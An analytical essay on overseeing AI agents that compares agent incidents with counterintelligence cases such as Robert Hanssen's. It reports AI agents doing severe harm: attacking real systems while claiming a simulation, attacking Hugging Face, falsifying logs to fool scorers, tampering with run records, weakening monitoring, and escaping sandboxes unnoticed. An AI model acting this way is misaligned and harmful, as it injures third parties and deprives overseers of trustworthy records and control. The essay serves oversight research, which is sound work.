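A rerun from the middle of a transcript cannot show how often an agent would get into the same trouble from the start. To measure this, Anthropic built new simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. It then counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of 150 runs. The rate was lower for two newer models, at 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

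The 82 percent comes from tests in which an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behavior, so it doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack anyone in ordinary work. Nobody knows how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear limits. The models also had a better excuse than in the original incidents, because whenever one did severe harm, it had first described at least part of the situation as fake, and this time it was right.

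An owner can also keep the transcript the same and swap the model. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time it took over at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost never declined when it took over from the research model just before that model attacked its neighbors on the network. A company that tested a replacement model on only one old incident could therefore be badly misled.

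The UK's AISI also had an incident with Mythos 5, which gave outsiders a chance to check the diagnosis. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise that deliberately gave it internet access. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79 percent chance of seeing no such actions, and one who ran it five times would have had a 31 percent chance.

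*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reenacted that exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 again reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so the problem is not unique to Anthropic's training. They recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated.

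### When the model is no longer available

An owner cannot question or rerun agents after losing access to their model. METR could not question the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR had transcripts of what the agents did but could not test what they would have done under different conditions.

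This left open some questions that reruns might have answered. The agents worked hard to disguise their actions from a scoring program, but seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. METR did not know why, but suggested that the agents might have picked up this attitude in training, because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, or from reading the paper that described the test. With access to the model, investigators could have removed the paper from some reruns and checked whether the agents became more careful about what they wrote in their reasoning.

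OpenAI had an obvious reason to restrict access to a model that had just helped attack another company, but encryption can do that while preserving the model. A company could keep the encrypted copy, decide in advance who may authorize its use, and run it for investigators on machines with no outside connection. In July Anthropic was discussing letting METR run the models involved in its own break-ins. A company that rents its models would need its supplier to promise to keep old versions available, since a newer version under the same name might behave differently.

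To rerun an agent, a company needs the model as well as the files, software and messages the agent had at the time. It can save these for a lone agent in a sealed workspace. But the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents answering one another's messages, and OpenAI could not readily supply the exact time of each action. Restarting one agent would mean reconstructing what all the others had written by that point in the attack, then deciding how they would respond if it did something new.

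A later copy of an agent may also give an unreliable account of the original agent's choice, even with the full transcript. The original agent wrote down only part of what led to its choice, and the copy has to infer the rest, much as an outsider would. Its explanation may therefore be a guess, even if it sounds like a memory. If the owner gives the copy only a summary, it has less information than a reviewer who reads the full transcript.

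### Training models to confess

A company could train its agents to report their own misconduct routinely instead of waiting for an incident. OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a December 2025 paper by Joglekar, Chen and colleagues. After a model gives its main answer, the researchers ask it for a confession, a separate account of whether it followed its instructions in letter and in spirit. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

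This arrangement avoids the mistake of penalizing incriminating thoughts. But it assumes that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward, as the researchers acknowledge. Lying is harder when the transcript contains plain evidence of cheating that the grader can check. If an agent has hidden the evidence, a false confession might earn it just as much reward.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke made-up facts, broken instructions, reward hacking and scheming. It often confessed to faults it had concealed in its main answer, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. If it misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about 22 percent of those.

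A model cannot confess to something it has not recognized as wrong, so Mythos 5 would be a hard case. It had written in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, and it might have stated in a confession, with apparent sincerity, that it had harmed nobody. The private-note experiment gives some support to a separate channel for admissions, since Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm twice as often in its private answers, but about three-quarters of those answers still did not acknowledge it.

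### When every agent raises the alarm

Self-reports also give people more to read. If each of 2 million runs a month ended with a 200-word confession, reading them all would take nearly 27,000 hours. A company would have to filter the confessions too, or ask agents to report only when they suspect that something is wrong. How well the second option works depends on how the company rewards agents for reporting.

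The economist Előd Takáts modeled a similar problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), in which banks monitor their customers' transactions and report suspected money laundering to the government. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal. If the fine is small, the bank has little reason to monitor or report. If the fine is very large, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions it barely suspects. In the extreme case, the bank reports every transaction, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported none.

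Suppose an agent under similar incentives estimates a probability *q* that something is wrong. It loses *c* points for making a report and *F* points for staying silent about a real problem. It does best by reporting whenever *q* × *F* is greater than *c*, so a larger penalty for silence makes it report on weaker suspicion.

Suppose that in one week agents accurately estimate a 50 percent chance of trouble in each of 20 runs, a 2 percent chance in each of 500, and a 0.1 percent chance in each of 10,000. Each group should contain about ten real problems. Reviewers have time for 100 reports, and all the reports look alike.

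| Penalty for silence, with a report costing 1 point | Reports | Real problems reported | Real problems reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 points | 520 | 20 | About 4 |
| 2,000 points | 10,520 | 30 | Fewer than 1 |

The harshest penalty makes the agents report three times as many real problems as the mildest does, but reviewers find almost none of them. A company that judged its agents by the share of problems they reported would think the policy was working.

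Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report. A company could likewise deduct points from an agent whenever it files a report. In the example, raising this deduction from 1 point to 200 would undo the effect of the 2,000-point penalty, because agents would again report only when they saw more than a 10 percent chance of trouble. If the deduction were too high, agents would stop reporting, so the company would have to set it according to how much time its reviewers have.

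The damage in the example also depends on the reports looking alike. A company could have each agent estimate the chance that there is a problem and reward it for accuracy. One standard method subtracts the square of the agent's error from its score. An agent that reports a 2 percent chance loses 0.98² points if there is a problem and 0.02² if there is not. If the true chance is 2 percent, it loses about 0.02 points on average by reporting 2 percent and 0.25 by reporting 50 percent, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Reviewers can then start with the reports that have the highest estimates. But the company has to know which suspicions were correct to calculate the scores, so people must still investigate a sample of them, including some that the agents rated as unlikely.

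## Do an organization's own agents conceal things as adversaries do?

Rewarding agents for accurate reports works only if the organization can later find out which reports were true. An agent that hid the evidence well enough could be rewarded for a false report. Intelligence services expect their targets to work hard to hide what they are doing. AI agents have sometimes tried to deceive their overseers too, but in most known cases they left the evidence in their own records. They may be more like a spy among a service's own staff than like a foreign army.

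### What concealment adds to overload

An adversary can hide true signals, which intelligence officers call denial, or send false ones, which they call deception. Japan used denial when its carriers kept radio silence on the way to Pearl Harbor, and the Americans used deception when they had Midway falsely report a broken water plant. Both tactics made what analysts read less reliable without giving them much more to read.

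Suppose that an attack comes in one month out of ten, and that troops move toward the border before 80 percent of attacks and in 10 percent of months without an attack. An analyst who sees troops moving can put the chance of an attack at 47 percent. If the enemy also stages a false movement in half of the attack-free months with no real movement, that chance falls to 14 percent. With denial, where the enemy stages nothing but hides half of its real movements, the chance of an attack in a month with no visible movement rises from about 2 percent to 7 percent.

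Fear of deception can also lead an intelligence service to reject true reports. In July 1993 Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had sold secrets to Moscow, approached an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in the garage of the officer's apartment building. According to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, Hanssen offered him summaries of the FBI's double agents, people who pretended to spy for the GRU while working for the Americans. The officer refused the package, and Russia then protested to the US government, apparently believing that the FBI had staged the offer. The suspicion was reasonable, because the FBI really was sending double agents to the GRU, but it led the Russians to turn down a list of them.

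A company could make the same mistake if its reviewers learn that some agents have faked log entries and begin dismissing true ones. Unlike the GRU officer, who had to accept or refuse the package on the spot, a company can check a suspicious entry against an outside service's record or rerun the agent.

### From honest error to hiding

Agents' failures differ in how much they damage the record that people later rely on.

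| Conduct | Invented example | State of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An agent pays an invoice twice because it misread a date | Accurate, and shows the mistake |
| Gaming a grader | An agent edits a test so that its code passes | Accurate, and shows the cheating |
| Falsifying records for a grader | An agent logs a check it never made, to earn points | Partly false |
| Hiding from overseers | An agent deletes the log of a theft | False or missing where it matters most |

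Real cases can mix honest error with concealment. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behavior from the previous six months. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes the behavior as hiding mistakes and making up data. An agent that hides a mistake may have begun with an honest error, but it has taken a small step toward hiding from overseers.

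Anthropic's four break-ins were serious, but Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions or evade oversight. This finding is firmer for the first three break-ins than for the fourth, which Anthropic had examined only briefly. The transcripts still may not reliably show what the models believed, because studies of the models' internal activity weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence.

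Mythos 5's excuses about a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors, even though the model made no apparent attempt to deceive it. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise warn that invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor. An overseer can therefore face some of the effects of deception even when no agent is trying to deceive it.

Agents may also deceive outsiders while leaving a record that their owners can read. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during its hacking tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer was in the position of an intelligence analyst facing an adversary, but the institute had the transcript.

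METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogs 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both knowingly exceeded its task and used some deception. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

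The way METR found these cases makes that conclusion less reassuring. METR took 18 from its own tests, 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. An agent that had successfully erased the evidence would probably not appear in any of these sources. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. It also used Claude Opus 4.7 to score the incidents within each level of severity, although seven came from Anthropic's report on that model.

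### False entries in the Hugging Face transcripts

Agents falsified records during the attack on Hugging Face. METR found false entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, called them easily noticed tests in a summary of the findings. The investigators did not see agents change OpenAI's original transcripts afterward. OpenAI had selected these transcripts for their connection with the message board, so the 7 percent is not a rate for agents in general.

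The agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer obtained by cheating, because they expected the scorer to find the answer's first appearance in the transcript and disqualify the agent. The agent that directed much of the work was itself poisoned, so it had a particular reason to tamper with logs. METR searched for attempts to deceive people and found that agents rarely seemed to have that aim.

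This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but it helps an investigator much less. Suppose an agent that pays suppliers expects a scoring program to award points for a fraud check, so it logs one it never ran. Six weeks later, an investigator looking into a stolen payment reads the entry and wrongly rules out the supplier, even though the agent had no plan to mislead the investigator.

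A few false entries can cast doubt on a large investigation. If 7 percent of transcripts contain one and nobody knows which, a finding based on ten randomly chosen transcripts has about a 52 percent chance of drawing on at least one of them (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). The false entry may be trivial, but the investigator has to check whether it affects the finding.

Motive matters more when a company tries to prevent a repeat. If a scoring program rewards false entries, the company can change the program, and agents that cared only about the score would then have no reason to make false entries. The change would not stop an agent that wanted to escape supervision. If agents develop a way to falsify records for a scorer, it would also work on a person who trusts the same records.

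### Could agents hide something larger?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, considered whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI.

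METR assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity: what harm they could do, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to find and shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

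METR was in a weaker position to do this work than the companies themselves. Any company could withdraw without explanation until it approved the release of its information, and could redact what it had shared. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An outside evaluator in this position resembles an intelligence service in that somebody else decides what it sees.

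The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked together for days without permission, though they did not quite form a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started their runs itself. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has also reported that its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Those attempts are much closer to hiding from overseers than anything in Anthropic's four break-ins. But the agents' reasoning remained readable in these cases, so a monitor that read it would have had plain evidence of what they were doing.

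AISI's sandbox experiments show that models can hide some actions when people ask them to. The newest model tested, code-named DERWENT, escaped the most weakly protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 32 percent of the attempts it carried out. That was lower than Mythos 5.2's 45 percent but more than twice the rate for earlier models. Because the models were following instructions, the results measure their ability to hide actions, not how often they would choose to.

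### Agents that suspect a test

An army that knows when a satellite will pass overhead can hide its trucks until the satellite has gone. An agent that could tell tests from real work might likewise behave well only during tests. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

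The 96 percent figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. An honest agent may well notice that a strange task looks like a test, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow it to say so, as long as it behaves consistently whether or not it is being tested. The danger is that an agent will act differently when it suspects a test.

Anthropic has some evidence that models' choices are affected when they treat a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which an investigator examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and an AI judge scored the results. In 43 percent of transcripts, the judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no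 indication of how the choices changed, or by how much.

A model may behave better or worse when it suspects a test. Testers usually worry that it will behave better. But Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems, so the idea of a test may have made it behave worse, or at least given it an excuse.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 5 percent when it does not. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs and never in real work. Testers would find misconduct in about 0.3 percent of their runs, roughly a seventeenth of the rate in real work. They could learn more from the runs in which the agent did not suspect a test. Out of 1,000 test runs, there would be 40 of these, about two of them with misconduct.

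Testers can separate the runs this way only if they know when the agent suspects a test, and the agent may not write its suspicion down. An organization can also make its tests harder to recognize by building them from its agents' real tasks, with the same tools and logs. An intelligence service can seldom control its target's surroundings this closely.

### The spy in the FBI's case system

Catching spies is more like overseeing AI agents when the spy works for the intelligence service itself. Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He betrayed dozens of American sources, and the Soviet authorities executed at least three of them.

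In his last period of spying, Hanssen got most of his information from the Automated Case Support system, which held the FBI's investigative files. The FBI owned the system, wrote its rules and gave him his access. A 2002 security study found that he had used only his ordinary access rights, without hacking into any files, according to Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002). The Inspector General reports that he made thousands of searches for secret information that he did not need for his job. He also searched for his own name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to see whether anyone was investigating him.

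In 1999 these searches led Hanssen to the FBI's hunt for a damaging spy, who later turned out to be Hanssen himself. The FBI had not intended to put the files from this case in the system, but staff had uploaded many of them anyway. The investigators were wrongly pursuing a CIA officer, and within a day Hanssen knew the officer's name.

Justice Department regulations required the system to have an audit function, which could have revealed his searches. The FBI missed them because it reviewed the audit trail only when somebody had made an allegation. The FBI also neglected its other advantages as an employer.

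| What the FBI could do | What it did |
|---|---|
| Restrict access to sensitive files | Let headquarters staff override the restrictions easily |
| Question him under a polygraph | Never did so in 25 years |
| Check his finances | Never asked for a detailed disclosure, while he banked Soviet cash in his own name a block from headquarters |
| Recheck his background | Did so once, in 1996, and left warning signs unresolved |
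| Follow up a report from his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, about unexplained cash | A supervisor dismissed it |

The FBI had reasons for some of these choices. After it arrested the CIA officer Aldrich Ames for spying in 1994, some FBI managers proposed random polygraph tests. The FBI's most senior leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives. When the FBI did question Hanssen, it accepted poor answers. He once tried to install password-breaking software on his work computer and explained that he needed it to connect to a color printer. Nobody disciplined him or noted the incident in his personnel or security file.

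Overload does not explain why the searches went unnoticed, because the FBI could have had its computers list employees who repeatedly looked up their own names and addresses, without anyone reading the whole audit trail. Hindsight makes this check look more obvious than it was, and some innocent employees must also have looked themselves up out of curiosity. But the Inspector General thought that Hanssen would have had great difficulty explaining his searches, and that an audit would have marked him as worth investigating. The FBI identified him in late 2000 from information it received, not from its own audit records.

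The case shows that ownership helps little when nobody uses it to check. OpenAI likewise had chain-of-thought monitors in July 2026 but did not run them on its hacking tests. Even after a disaster, an organization may be slow to start checking. In 2003, two years after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI still relied on the agents in charge of each case to review who had opened the case's files, and did not alert them when someone tried to open one without authorization. It said that technical changes would not be "a smart business decision" because it planned to replace the system. Four years later, the Inspector General found that security had improved but still had gaps, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007).

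The Inspector General recommended audits to detect employees who used the FBI's computers to find out whether they were under investigation. This recommendation applies almost directly to AI agents, since a company could search for agents that open files about their own monitors or scorers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to learn how their scorer worked.

### One employee and thousands of copies

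The FBI could not rerun Hanssen's career from 1979 to see what he would have done under stricter supervision. It set one trap for him, a job at headquarters where it could watch him, but only after identifying him as a spy. An owner of AI agents can set a trap for thousands of copies of an agent before giving any of them real work. None of the copies would remember the trap, although they might recognize it as a test.

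Copying also changes the pattern of risk. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being a spy. The agency should expect about one spy and would almost never have more than five. Now suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one model, with a one-in-10,000 chance that the model is disposed to steal secrets whenever it can. The average number of thieves is again one, but the company will have either none, which is almost certain, or 10,000.

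Real agents are less uniform than this. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to attack Hugging Face. But copies of a model do share tendencies, so an overseer can learn something about thousands of runs by studying a few closely, whereas the FBI could not have learned about Hanssen by studying his colleagues.

The same similarity can defeat a common way of finding spies, which is to look for the employee who behaves differently from everyone else. At the height of the attack on Hugging Face, the vast majority of agents using the message board were taking part, so a monitor that compared agents with one another could have flagged the ones that refused.

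Agents can also recruit each other quickly. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents from the attack and found that nine had received work traceable to a single coordinating agent. Hanssen tried to interest the KGB in recruiting his best friend, but he could not assign tasks to hundreds of colleagues in a few days.

### Which failures deserve the reviewers' time?

People who oversee agents could reasonably give most of their attention to failures that routine monitoring can catch. METR put all 44 of its cases in this group, including those that involved deception. Such failures can be serious, as Anthropic's break-ins were, and reading the right transcripts would have revealed those break-ins. An organization that leaves plain evidence of wrongdoing unread for months will gain little from an elaborate search for well-hidden deception.

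The argument for concentrating on concealment is that one hidden failure can do more harm than many visible ones. Nearly all of Hanssen's colleagues were loyal, but their loyalty didn't protect the people he betrayed. Visible failures also tend to end sooner because people can notice and correct them, while a hidden one can continue for years. Nobody can count the failures that remain hidden, so a list of known cases is weak evidence that well-concealed ones are rare.

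The choice between these positions depends partly on how many concealed failures ordinary checks would catch. Hanssen's case suggests that they would catch the careless ones. The Inspector General concluded that he was no "master spy", and he once used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the KGB. But a more careful spy might never have been caught, and so could not be studied.

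Routine reading is therefore a sensible place to start, because it will find the open failures and some of the hidden ones. An organization should still reserve some time for checks that do not depend on an agent's own account, such as comparing its transcripts with the records of outside services. It could apply these checks more closely to agents that hold passwords or can change the logs, just as the Inspector General recommended that the FBI consider closer checks on employees with unusually broad access to sensitive information.
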